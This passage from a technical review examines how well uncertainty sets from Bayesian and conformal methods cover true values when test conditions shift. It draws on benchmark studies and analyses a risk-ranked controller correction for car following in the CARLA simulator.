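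Lawal and colleagues measured the damage that this kind of split can do. They used NASA's simulated data on turbofan engines, where each row holds one engine's sensor readings at one point in its life, and the task is to predict how many cycles the engine has left. They calibrated conformal intervals in two ways. In one version, the calibration set consisted of whole engines that the model had not trained on. In the other, it consisted of random rows, so the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines. They then tested both versions on new engines with the same type of fault:

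| Split conformal prediction, nominal 95% | Whole engines | Random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on new engines | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Coverage in the worst band of remaining life | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Average width, as a share of the target's range | 0.66 | 0.50 |

A model predicts more rows from an engine it has seen more accurately than rows from a new engine. As a result, the calibration errors were too small and the intervals too narrow. Three other conformal methods also lost coverage in this way, but not as much.

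This happened without any change in operating conditions, and a test split by row would not have revealed it. Calibration and test rows chosen at random from the same engines are exchangeable, so coverage would have been about the intended 95%. In car following, a run corresponds to an engine and a frame to a row. An engineer who calibrated on Miao and colleagues' validation pairs could make the same mistake.

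A split by run removes this fault, but the new runs may still pass through familiar places. In the standard split of NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues also trained the same models on a split that separates training and test scenes geographically, then compared both versions on scenes that neither had seen. Models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the geographic split, while a model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. For one of the models, the drop was 6.9 points where a drive in the standard training set had passed the same spot, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

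Poh and colleagues measured driving scores, not coverage, and an earlier experiment they cite had a different result. In that experiment, Löwens and colleagues removed one city from the training data and found no drop for one model, on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues removed the same city, tested two other models on recorded scenes, and found that both lost about 11 points there. They leave open whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes.

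Memory for places could also affect state sets through the perception module, which receives the whole image, although a distance, a lane offset and a heading angle alone can hardly be used to identify a street. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the module's two networks on images from the CARLA simulator but do not report which roads and weather those images showed. If they were the same as in the recorded pairs, the module's errors in those pairs would be smaller than on a new road. The Bayesian network would then learn sets that are too narrow for new roads, for the same reason as in the engine experiment. A proper test must also keep its scenarios out of the perception module's training data.

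Only a split by scenario directly tests coverage in unseen conditions, and the result depends on which scenarios the engineers withhold. If the training data include light and heavy fog, withholding medium fog tests coverage between known conditions, while withholding fog heavier than any in the training data tests coverage beyond them, which is usually harder to achieve. In either case, the effective sample size for a claim about new weather is closer to the number of withheld weather settings than to the number of frames.

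### Testing calibration region by region

Engineers can look for the regions of the input space where a network's sets have the right coverage, instead of relying on one average coverage figure. Walker and colleagues propose trusting a Bayesian network only in those regions, and use two hypothesis tests to find them.

The binomial test counts how many true values in a region fall inside the network's 95% intervals. With 200 test cases, the expected count is 190, and the region passes at the 1% significance level if the count is between 181 and 197. A lower count means the intervals are too narrow or off-centre, and a higher count means they are too wide. Passing is only weak evidence of 95% coverage, because a region with a true coverage of 92% would pass about four times in five.

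The other test divides each squared error by the variance that the network predicted and averages the results. If the predictions are Gaussian and correct, the average is close to 1. With 200 cases, the region passes if the average is between about 0.76 and 1.28. This test uses the size of every error, not just whether the true value fell inside the region, but it relies on the Gaussian assumption.

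Walker and colleagues tried both tests on networks trained on a noisy cubic curve. The training inputs ran from −5 to 5, with the middle 30% of the data removed, and the test inputs ran from −6 to 6. Both tests rejected the predictions below −5 and above 5. In the central gap, the results depended on the training method. Two methods, one of them variational, gave calibrated predictions there despite the missing data, while two others were overconfident or biased in part of the gap. Test data from the gap were therefore needed to tell whether the intervals would fail there.

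Large regions make a fault hard to locate, and small ones contain too few cases for a meaningful test, so *Multi-Scale Uncertainty Calibration Testing for Bayesian Neural Networks Using Ball Trees* (Walker and Hanebeck) tests nested regions of several sizes. *Local Calibration Testing in Supervised Machine Learning Models Using Input Space Kernels* (Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck) instead centres spheres of several sizes on the current input, so that a system could check its predictions while running.

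Walker, Klaus and colleagues write in *Local Modified Cramér–von Mises Distance for Uncertainty Calibration Assessment in Regression* that the choice of regions can change whether the same network is judged well calibrated. They avoid fixed regions by measuring the distance between predictions and test data around any chosen input. They add a penalty near the edge of the test data, where this distance drops to zero and would otherwise make an unfamiliar input look well calibrated.

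If engineers define the test regions by the network's input y, a region can pass because of its clear-weather cases even if coverage is too low in fog, since y does not include the weather. In a simulator they know x and e, so they can define regions by true distance and fog density instead. The tests also assume independent cases. With ρ = 0.3, 200 frames from four runs carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, so the binomial test would reject calibrated regions far too often. And if engineers test 60 regions at the 1% level, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one can reach 45%.

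### A protocol for unseen scenarios

A simulator study could measure coverage in unseen scenarios with the following steps:

1. **Fix the method.** Before any testing, choose N, the rule that turns samples into a set, the nominal coverage and the quantities that the set must contain. Miao and colleagues chose their network's size and prior by trial, which is fine as long as the test scenarios play no part in the choice.
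2. **Withhold whole scenarios.** Define a scenario by its fog, rain, light and road. Draw one test group at random from conditions between the training settings and another from harsher conditions. Keep both out of the perception module's fine-tuning, the Bayesian network's training and any calibration.
3. **Add a control group.** Record new runs in the training weather and on the training roads, to separate the effect of new conditions from faults that the sets have everywhere.
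4. **Use enough scenarios.** With 100 scenarios of 50 frames in each group, a correlation of 0.3 and coverage near 91%, the margin of error is about ±3 points.
5. **Include dangerous states.** Start some runs with short gaps, and let the uncorrected controller drive in others. Drives with a safe controller contain few such states.
6. **Report more than the average.** For each group, give coverage, width in metres and the Winkler score, with confidence intervals from resampling whole scenarios. Break coverage down by weather and true distance. Count misses at the lower end separately, and give the longest series of consecutive misses.
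7. **Compare with a simple alternative.** Calibrate a constant-width interval around the module's estimate, using whole training scenarios that the Bayesian network did not train on. If the Bayesian sets are no narrower at the same coverage, their extra complexity has gained nothing.
8. **Check the other possible states.** For a sample of readings, search the simulator for every distance and weather setting that gives nearly the same reading, and report how often the set contains them all.

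If coverage is 95% in the control group and 75% in harsher weather, with sets of the same width in both, the network has learned the familiar errors correctly, but its sets do not widen when the errors grow. If coverage is 75% in the control group too, the more likely cause is noise the model leaves out or poorly chosen training settings, which engineers should correct before collecting data in more kinds of weather.

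## Benchmarks: coverage when test conditions change

Lawal and colleagues measured coverage in conditions absent from the training data, using engineering data instead of perception outputs. They trained 12 methods to return 95% intervals on seven public datasets, then tested them under three degrees of distribution shift. Each dataset has one target and between 4 and 15 inputs, and no method trained on more than 3,000 rows. Each task is therefore roughly similar in size to learning the distance to a car from a perception output of three numbers.

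### Three degrees of shift

Each dataset has a shift variable, such as the outdoor temperature at a power plant or the age of a concrete sample. The mildest test is in-distribution, with training and test cases split at random from the same conditions.

Under soft shift, training and test cases cover the same range in different proportions. A case one standard deviation above the shift variable's average has an 18% chance of going into the training data, and a case one standard deviation below it has an 82% chance.

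Under hard shift, the training data contains few or no examples of the test conditions. For the power plant, the methods train on the coolest 75% of hours and predict output in the hottest 25%.

The table gives average results over the seven datasets for six of the methods. Width is the average interval length as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Coverage in distribution | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
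|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Dropout network | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformalised Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |

A dropout network switches off random units at prediction time and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting predictions. The ensemble has five networks that start training from different random weights. Conformalised quantile regression is quantile regression followed by conformal calibration.

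The Bayesian network's coverage fell from 96% in distribution to 90% under soft shift, a drop that could be due to chance. Under hard shift it fell to 54%, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. Noise left out of the intervals cannot explain this second drop, because the network has a variance output. The intervals were too narrow for the network's errors under hard shift, where its root mean squared error was 30% of the target's range, up from 6% in distribution. If the errors were Gaussian, a constant-width 95% interval would have to extend 1.96 times this error on each side, for a total width of 119% of the range. The network's intervals averaged 29%.

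The subgroup figures give reason for caution about mild shifts. In three of the datasets, each subgroup is a range of values of the shift variable, so the lowest subgroup coverage shows how well the intervals perform furthest from the training conditions.

### Errors that outgrow the intervals

Across methods and datasets, coverage fell most where the prediction error grew most (rank correlation 0.74). To see why, suppose the errors are Gaussian and an interval has exactly 95% coverage in training conditions. If the typical error then grows by a factor k while the interval's width stays the same, coverage becomes the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 1.96/k of zero. The last column below applies this formula to the median growth in error that Lawal and colleagues report for each dataset.

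| Target | Training conditions | Hard-shift conditions | Growth in error | Coverage at fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times | 84% |
| Remaining engine life | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times | 84% |
| Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times | 67% |
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6 times | 41% |
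| Heating load | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 times | 27% |
| Compressor decay in a ship | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14 times | 11% |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times | 2% |

The engine and carbon monoxide datasets have conditional shift, where the inputs still look familiar. For these two, the fixed-width formula gives an average coverage of 76%, and the measured average was 81% across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The other five datasets require extrapolation beyond the training range of inputs, and there the formula gives 33% and the measured average was 46%. This rough comparison suggests that the intervals widened in new conditions, but only enough to make up for a small part of the extra error.

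How an interval behaves outside the training range depends on the type of model. Methods built from decision trees return a constant beyond the last value at which a tree splits. Lawal and colleagues trained such models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them at 40%. At 40% glazing, two of the tree models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the same as at 25%, but the observed average was 25.4. Coverage was between 2% and 4% for every tree-based method. Conformal calibration did not help, because it set the amount of widening using buildings where the predictions were about right. The conformalised quantile regression in the first table also uses trees, so its 56% coverage does not predict the coverage of a conformalised neural network.

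A Gaussian process returns to its prior away from the training data, and its intervals widen. The kernel controls how fast this happens by setting how quickly the correlation between two cases falls with the distance between them. On the ship data, one kernel gave 100% coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's entire range and so had no practical use.

Networks with ReLU activations extrapolate linearly, and their variance output was not trained on data from the new region. If all the sampled networks continue the same trend, their predictions agree even when the trend is wrong. Under hard shift, the ensemble's widths still rose with error (median rank correlation 0.65), but coverage was only 60%. Multiplying all the widths by a constant might restore coverage, but the right constant depends on errors in the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a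 constant learned from the old conditions would work.

### Tuning on familiar data

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on training conditions only, as an engineer would have to before deployment. The tuned version beat the default settings in 59% of cases in distribution, 58% under soft shift, and 49% under hard shift, which is about what chance would give. Improvement on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvement in distribution and 0.04 with improvement under hard shift.

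The average change in coverage is about zero because large gains and losses cancel out. For the conformalised Gaussian process, the tuned kernel cut coverage on the ship data from 100% to 54% and raised it on the heating data from 25% to 72%. Kernels that fit equally well inside the training range can behave very differently outside it, and validation on cases from inside the range cannot reveal the difference.

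The same applies to a Bayesian network's prior and to the factor λ on its KL term. An engineer who adjusts λ until the state sets have 95% coverage on validation drives learns almost nothing about which λ would suit heavier fog.

### Abstaining instead of guessing

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, kept most of its coverage under hard shift, but it usually gave no informative answer. Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration case equally, while the weighted version weights each case in proportion to how much more common its inputs are in the test conditions than in the training conditions. The threshold is the score at which the cumulative weight of the calibration cases reaches 95% of the total. This total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is unknown and treated as infinite.

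Suppose there are 99 calibration cases with weight 1 and the new case has weight w. A finite threshold exists only if

w / (99 + w) ≤ 0.05

so w can be at most about 5.2. If the new inputs are typical of the test conditions and very rare in training, w is larger and the threshold is infinite. The interval then contains every possible value, which satisfies the coverage guarantee trivially, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out. Lawal and colleagues count such an interval as an abstention.

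Under hard shift the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% for the five extrapolation datasets. On the datasets where it answered at all, its results were:

| Dataset | Abstained | Coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | 37% | 97% |
| Carbon monoxide | 68% | 95% |
| Power plant | 95% | 93% |
| Concrete | 97% | 67% |

The figure for concrete is imprecise because it comes from about eight answers per run, but it shows that answering rarely does not make the answers correct. The good results on engines and carbon monoxide come with no guarantee either, because weights computed from the inputs can correct for a change in how common each input is, but not for a change in how inputs relate to outputs.

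Even under soft shift, where the theory applies, the method abstained on 54% of heating cases and 76% of yacht cases because the effective size of the calibration sample, (Σw)²/Σw², was small. For example, 100 calibration cases have an effective size of only about 12 if 10 of them have weight 10 and 90 have weight 0.1. The effective size for the heating data was also about 12. Better weights would not solve this, since the method abstained slightly more often with exact weights (28%) than with estimated ones (26%).

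In a car, the method would first need a batch of readings from the new conditions to estimate the weights, but it would not need the true distances for those readings. It would also miss any fog that leaves the readings in their usual range. When the method abstains, it returns the set of all distances, which includes a car directly ahead, so a controller that must be safe for every state in the set would have to brake each time. Lawal and colleagues recommend planning for abstentions with a conservative default, a human review or an extra measurement.

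### The closest dataset to a perception module

The five extrapolation datasets are a poor match for a perception module, because fog can leave the module's readings in their usual range. The carbon monoxide data are a much closer match. In these data, y is a low-cost sensor's signals, x is the true gas concentration, and the season affects the relation between them.

This dataset had the mildest result of the seven, with hard-shift coverage between 71% and 92%, depending on the method. Lawal and colleagues also followed four methods month by month. All four had coverage between 93% and 97% on held-out hours from before December, so testing on the autumn months did not reveal the drop that followed. From December to March, coverage was 86–93% for conformalised quantile regression, 77–84% for the ensemble and 69–74% for the Gaussian process.

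The gas sensor is probably an optimistic comparison for the Bayesian network of Miao and colleagues, because the models in the benchmark receive temperature and humidity as inputs, while that network receives no information about the weather. A gas sensor's response also tends to drift gradually, whereas an object detector can lose a car from one frame to the next.

The seven datasets also differ from driving in having no control loop. The interval predicted for carbon monoxide this hour does not affect the concentration in the next. In a car, an overly optimistic interval can delay braking and so produce the short gaps that are scarce in the training data. Coverage on a fixed set of test cases does not measure this effect.

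### The effect of leaving out noise

Kompa and colleagues ran a large comparison of coverage in 2020. On nine regression datasets without shift, their variational networks averaged 95.9% coverage at a nominal 95%, ranging from 91% on wine quality to 98% on yacht hulls. Dropout networks averaged 60% and ensembles 63%.

The low figures come largely from how the intervals were built. The dropout interval came from 200 predictions per case, with the top and bottom 2.5% removed. The ensemble interval was built the same way from the predictions of 40 networks. Both intervals therefore include the spread of the predictions but not the noise in the outcome. Five of the nine datasets also appear in the work of Lawal and colleagues, whose dropout networks also output a variance. On those five, coverage ranged from 39% to 92% without the noise. With the noise included, in-distribution coverage was at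 least 92% on every dataset.

As printed, Miao and colleagues' construction also leaves out the noise. The two studies split the data and tuned the networks differently, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that leaving out the noise can lower coverage by tens of percentage points even before test conditions change.

Kompa and colleagues tested changed conditions only on image classification, where the prediction is a set of labels. For handwritten digits, the variational Bayesian network's sets contained the right digit in nearly 100% of unaltered images, with an average of 1.5 labels per set. When the images were rotated, the sets grew to 4.9 labels, but coverage fell to 71%. An ordinary network's sets grew only to 1.7 labels and had 47% coverage. The Bayesian network did best on this task, but ensembles and dropout did better on colour photographs with added noise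 or blur.

When the images moved sideways, the width of the variational network's sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the shift. A sudden increase in width might therefore be a useful warning even when the sets are still too small. But these networks received the altered images as input, not just a distance estimate.

### Regression from images

Gustafsson and colleagues tested networks that estimate a single number from an image, which is closer to what a perception module does. They compared five common methods, including quantile regression and ensembles of five networks, but none that used a posterior over the weights. They first adjusted each method's intervals to have 90% coverage on validation images. The table gives the range of coverage across the five methods on the test images.

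| Task | Change between training and test | Coverage at nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Count cells in synthetic images | None | 90–91% |
| Count cells in synthetic images | Counts outside the training range added | 50–59% |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 82–87% |
| Estimate heart volume from ultrasound | Filled instead of contracted heart | 60–80% |
| Measure skin lesions | Australia instead of Austria | 71–82% |
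| Measure cell nuclei in tissue | Images from another source | 55–84% |
| Measure buildings from the air | Rural Austria instead of two US cities | 64–81% |

In the synthetic test with added counts, about half of the images still had counts in the training range. If the intervals kept 90% coverage on those images, that half contributed about 45 percentage points of the overall coverage, and the intervals covered only about 10% to 27% of the images with new counts.

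Gustafsson and colleagues also let the networks abstain from predicting on some images. One method models the density of the network's internal features on the training images and rejects images whose features are unusual. On the cell counts, it rejected 46% of the images and raised coverage from 54% to 89%. On the heart scans, it rejected 29% of the images and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%.

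In general, rejecting unusual images worked almost perfectly on synthetic images and made little difference on real ones, and Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why. This gap matters for driving research, much of which uses simulators. A fog alarm based on image features that works well in CARLA could be much less effective on a real road.

### A more exact posterior

Following the exact posterior more closely may not reduce these failures. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior much better than variational training, and still found Bayesian networks that did worse than ordinary ones on altered images.

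The cause is the same as in the earlier example of a fog sensor that always read zero, and it also affects inputs that always move together in the training data. Suppose a network receives readings u₁ and u₂ from two fog sensors that agreed on every recorded drive. A hidden unit computes w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, which can be written as

(w₁ + w₂)(u₁ + u₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(u₁ − u₂)/2

In training, the two sensor readings u₁ and u₂ are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. With an independent Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. If dirt then covers one sensor and the readings differ by 2, the unit's input gains a random term with a standard deviation of 1.41, unrelated to anything in the data. Ordinary training with weight decay makes the two weights equal, so this term disappears. Izmailov and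 colleagues prove the same for any linear relation among the inputs, and a similar result for small image patches in a convolutional network.

Variational training with independent weights largely avoids the problem, but it does so by underestimating the uncertainty in the weights. Suppose the data alone would determine the sum of the weights with a variance of 1/99. Each weight then has a factorised variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, by the earlier rule for Gaussian posteriors. The difference between the weights has a standard deviation of 0.14, a tenth of its value in the exact posterior.

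This makes predictions steadier. On handwritten digits with added noise, the variational network classified 62.5% correctly, against 43.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for ordinary training. For a state set, however, the same effect removes some of the widening a Bayesian network is supposed to provide in unfamiliar conditions. Izmailov and colleagues mainly studied accuracy, not interval coverage, so their results do not show which posterior would give better state sets. The exact posterior would at least react to the dirty sensor, by an amount that depends on the prior.

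They also propose a prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It improves accuracy on many altered images. In the example, this prior would again make the difference between the weights small, so an engineer who wants the set to widen when the sensors disagree might prefer the ordinary prior.

### Adding a conformal step to a Bayesian network

Conformal calibration can correct a Bayesian network's coverage in familiar conditions, but the correction does not automatically carry over to new ones. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024), a variational network reached the stated coverage only after a conformal step. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), conformal sets from five kidney disease models had 80–98% coverage on the original test data but 21–25% on another group of patients.

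Conformal prediction can lower coverage under shift. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction*, studied this for image classification with five ways of training the network, including variational training. They suggest that when the network is too cautious on the calibration data, conformal prediction shrinks its sets, which may then cover less in new conditions, while for a network that is too confident, the sets grow and coverage may improve.

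Suppose the errors in a distance estimate are Gaussian, and the Bayesian intervals have 98% coverage on clear-weather calibration drives when the target is 95%. The conformal step shortens the intervals from 2.33 to 1.96 standard deviations on each side. If errors double in fog, coverage there falls to 67% with the conformal step, compared with 76% without it.

When a set is the range of N samples, N can determine whether a conformal step widens or shrinks it. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) uses the range of 19 samples, which has an expected coverage of 90% for a calibrated model, in agreement with the earlier formula. With a 95% target, a conformal step would widen that set but shrink the range of 100 samples, which has an expected coverage of 98%. Engineers who add the step should therefore report coverage in new conditions both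 with and without it.

Zou and Liu (2024) prove in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* that a modified conformal method remains valid in an unseen domain. Any such proof has to assume a limit on how far the new domain can differ from the old ones, since otherwise the argument about untested cases would apply. To rely on the guarantee in a car, someone would have to justify that limit for weather nobody has recorded.

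### Using benchmark results for one perception module

The benchmarks strongly suggest that neither a method's family nor its results on a random split are good grounds for trusting its stated coverage in new conditions. They are much less useful for predicting how far coverage will fall for a particular module. On the five extrapolation datasets of Lawal and colleagues, coverage ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the method and the dataset. No method had the best Winkler score on more than two of the seven datasets. A statistical test detected no systematic difference in the rankings under hard shift (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets it could easily have missed a real one.

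It is also hard to judge by eye which new conditions will be difficult. Gustafsson and colleagues trained networks on aerial images of Austin and Chicago, then tested them on rural Austria, Vienna and a county in the US state of Washington. They found no clear trend towards a smaller drop in coverage for another city or another part of the United States. An engineer cannot assume that light fog is a milder test than low sun just because it looks milder.

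A few labelled measurements from the new conditions are more informative. Lawal and colleagues recommend comparing the prediction error on these measurements with the error on validation data. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and centred on zero, 50 independent foggy readings are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10% (one standard error). That is enough to detect a doubling of the standard deviation, which would reduce the coverage of a fixed-width 95% interval to about 67%. The 50 readings should come from separate drives, and they need a reference measurement of distance that fog does not affect.

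## Driving simulations that use the set to correct the controller

The Bayesian network returns a set of possible states, but the controller acts on a single estimate. Miao and colleagues rank these states by risk, and their controller acts as if the riskiest one were true. For example, when a reading of 30 metres could mean that the car ahead is 20 or 30 metres away, the controller responds as if it were 20 metres away.

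### The risk function and the safety theorem

A risk function J assigns a number to each state. Miao and colleagues require that if J(a) ≥ J(b), any command that keeps the car in the invariant set R from state a also keeps it in R from state b. If only following distance matters, a shorter distance can count as a higher risk, since braking that is hard enough at 20 metres is also hard enough at 30.

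At each step, the corrected system takes the output y = h(xₜ, e) and finds the state x̂ with the highest risk among those in both M⁻¹(y) and R. It then gives the controller the output that perfect perception, h*, would produce at x̂:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h*(x̂)))

The theorem states that a car that starts in R stays there if h conforms to M and J meets the condition. For a car at xₜ in R, the proof has four steps:

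1. By conformance, xₜ is in M⁻¹(y). It is also in R, so it is one of the candidates for x̂.
2. The controller is safe with perfect perception, so its command for x̂ would keep a car at x̂ in R.
3. Since x̂ has the highest risk of all candidates, J(x̂) ≥ J(xₜ).
4. By the condition on J, the same command also keeps the car in R from xₜ.

The proof is correct, but both assumptions can fail. If the set misses the true state, step 1 fails. All N samples could even fall outside R, and Miao and colleagues do not specify what the car does then. If the ranking is wrong, step 4 fails even if the set contains the true state.

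### Left, right and the car ahead

Miao and colleagues illustrate the condition using distance from the lane centre as the risk. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the set includes positions 1.2 metres left of the centre and 1.0 metres right of it. The left position is riskier, so the controller steers right. If the car is actually at the right position, this moves it towards the lane boundary.

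No risk function J can satisfy the condition across all of R for a car that has to steer. Because J puts all states in a single order, the condition implies that any command that is safe in the riskiest state of R is safe everywhere in R. One fixed command would then keep the car safe forever, without a camera. Full braking is such a command for following distance alone, but no steering command is, because a car drifting left and a car drifting right need opposite commands.

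The proof requires the condition to hold only among the states in one set, so the theorem can still apply when the set is narrow and lies on one side of the lane. The condition is most likely to fail when the set is wide, which is also when correction matters most.

Lane position and following distance can conflict too. Suppose the set contains one state in the lane centre, 8 metres behind the lead car, and another near the lane boundary, 30 metres behind it. If the state near the boundary ranks higher, the controller steers towards the centre but does not brake for a car that may be 8 metres ahead.

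A controller could instead brake for the shortest distance in the set and choose its steering separately. More generally, it could look for a command that keeps every state in the set inside R, and slow down if there is none. Similarly, the planner in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) draws an ellipse that should contain the centre of another vehicle with a chosen probability, and avoids every position where the car could touch a vehicle centred in that ellipse.

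The risk function in the driving experiment has a further problem. Let θ be the heading angle, d the lane offset, D the distance to the lead car, L the lane width and W the length of a car. The formula is

J(x) = max( 0.2/|θ − π/2|, 0.4/|d − L/2|, 0.4/|D − W| )

This calculation uses the weights from the earlier draft by Miao and colleagues because the posted version is missing one. The lane and distance terms have equal weights, so the smaller margin gives the larger risk. A car in a 3.5-metre lane is never more than 1.75 metres from the nearer boundary. If all lengths are in metres and d is the distance from the lane centre, the lead car can therefore affect the ranking only when it is within 1.75 metres of a collision.

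For example, a sample 0.3 metres off centre and 25 metres from a collision has a risk of 0.28, while one 0.2 metres off centre and 8 metres from a collision has a risk of 0.26. The controller therefore acts as if it had 25 metres left. If d is instead positive on one side and negative on the other, the formula accounts for only one lane boundary. The lane risk is then 2 for a car 0.2 metres from that boundary, but 0.12 for a car 0.2 metres from the opposite one.

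The code may scale the variables differently. Miao and colleagues write that they chose the weights by trial to satisfy the condition on J, but they do not report checking that it holds. They compare the condition to "monotonic safety", an assumption that ranks states by the probability of staying safe for the rest of a drive. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) did check that assumption in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*.

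The assumption can fail even for a car braking in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle. In one of Cleaveland and colleagues' examples, a car travelling at 11 metres per second has a 31.5% chance of stopping in time from 13 metres away and a 29.6% chance from 14 metres, because its detector works better at short range. Miao and colleagues' condition compares the same command in two states, so this example does not contradict it. In a small braking model, the assumption held fully for 15 of 17 pairs of states. The two exceptions were probably near points where the controller changes how hard it brakes. Miao and colleagues could test their condition in the same way, by applying one command to many pairs of simulated states.

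### Results in 54 scenarios

Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA on tracks with the three lane shapes from training. They used six weather settings, five with decreasing amounts of fog and rain and one with clear skies. YOLOv8n detected the lead car and LaneNet detected the lane.

Three controllers used the same speed control and braking rule but steered differently. Pure Pursuit steers using a chosen look-ahead distance. Stanley uses the car's heading and its offset from the lane centre. The third uses a simple geometric rule that Miao and colleagues call kinematic control. The three tracks, six weather settings and three controllers make 54 scenarios. A scenario is unsafe if the car hits the lead car or leaves its lane.

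| Perception | Safe, clear weather | Safe, fog and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9 of 9 | 45 of 45 |
| Learned | 9 of 9 | 0 of 45 |
| Learned, with correction | 9 of 9 | 33 of 45 |

The controllers could handle these tracks in the drives with perfect perception, so the 45 failures come from perception. Miao and colleagues searched by hand for weather that made perception fail, so these results do not show how often it would fail in ordinary fog.

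The correction recovered 73% of the unsafe scenarios, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 59–84%. This interval treats the 45 scenarios as independent, although they share five weather settings, three tracks and three controllers, so the uncertainty for a new controller or new weather is larger than it indicates. Miao and colleagues report no repeated drives of the same scenario, so it is unclear how often a different random draw of weights would change a scenario from safe to unsafe.

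In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. This is good evidence that it did not just stop, but completion time is a weak measure of caution because a car following another can hardly finish much later than the car ahead. At 15 metres per second, an extra 15 metres of following distance delays the finish by one second, or 2.5% of a 40-second drive.

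The delay also varied little with the weather. With kinematic steering on the left curve, it was 3.2% in all six settings, including clear skies. Across all completed drives, the average was 2.6% in clear weather and 2.9% in fog and rain. The corrected car therefore seems to have been about as cautious in clear weather as in fog, which is plausible because the Bayesian network receives no information about the weather.

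### Misses in drives that ended safely

At the measured coverage of 91.2%, a drive of 280 steps would have about 25 misses. If misses were independent, only about 1% of 50-step stretches would have none (0.912⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01). The theorem's assumption would then fail in nearly every drive, yet 33 drives in bad weather ended safely.

Many misses are harmless. The lead car may be further away than the set allows, or far enough away that the miss doesn't change the right command, as when the set runs from 60 to 65 metres and the true distance is 57. An isolated wrong command also has little time to cause harm. Leaving R doesn't necessarily cause an immediate collision, because R can exclude states that are still safe. Miao and colleagues only approximate R, so its boundary may not be exact.

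The length of a series of misses therefore matters more than the total number of misses. Suppose a car gets into trouble only after five dangerous misses in a row, and half of all misses are dangerous. If misses are independent, this would happen in about one in 23,000 drives of 280 steps. Now suppose each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a series lasts 10 steps on average, and all misses in a series are on the same side. About 55% of drives would then contain five dangerous misses in a row, although overall coverage is 91.2% in both cases.

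Real detectors tend to miss an obstacle several frames in a row, so Cleaveland and colleagues made the chance of detection in their braking model depend on the last three outcomes as well as on distance. Their simulated car used a detection only if the detector had found the obstacle in at least two of the last three frames. This filter removes single errors but not long runs of them, and 20 of their 300 CARLA drives still ended in a crash.

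### The 12 failures

Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to non-conformance because, according to the logs, the set missed the true state at some point in each of these drives. This is weak evidence if nearly every drive contains misses, but much stronger if the 33 recovered drives had none. In that case, the sets in the 12 failed drives would have about 67% coverage, assuming all 45 drives contributed equally to the 91.2% figure. The logs could be used to tell these cases apart, but Miao and colleagues do not report the number of misses per drive or whether a series of misses came just before each failure.

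The failures were very uneven across the controllers:

| Weather | Pure Pursuit | Stanley | Kinematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most fog and rain) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

If the 12 failures had been spread at random among the 45 scenarios, the chance that at least one controller would have had none is about 0.9%. The controllers differ only in steering, so steering must have contributed to many of the failures. Seven of the 12 occurred on the left curve, three on the right curve and two on the straight road, so most were probably lane departures, though Miao and colleagues do not say how many were collisions.

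One possible cause is that the two controllers bring the car into different states. The recorded pairs came from a "safe controller" that Miao and colleagues do not identify. If it steered like the kinematic controller, the training data would contain more of the lane offsets and headings that the kinematic controller produces than of those from Pure Pursuit. Coverage would then be lower with Pure Pursuit in the same fog.

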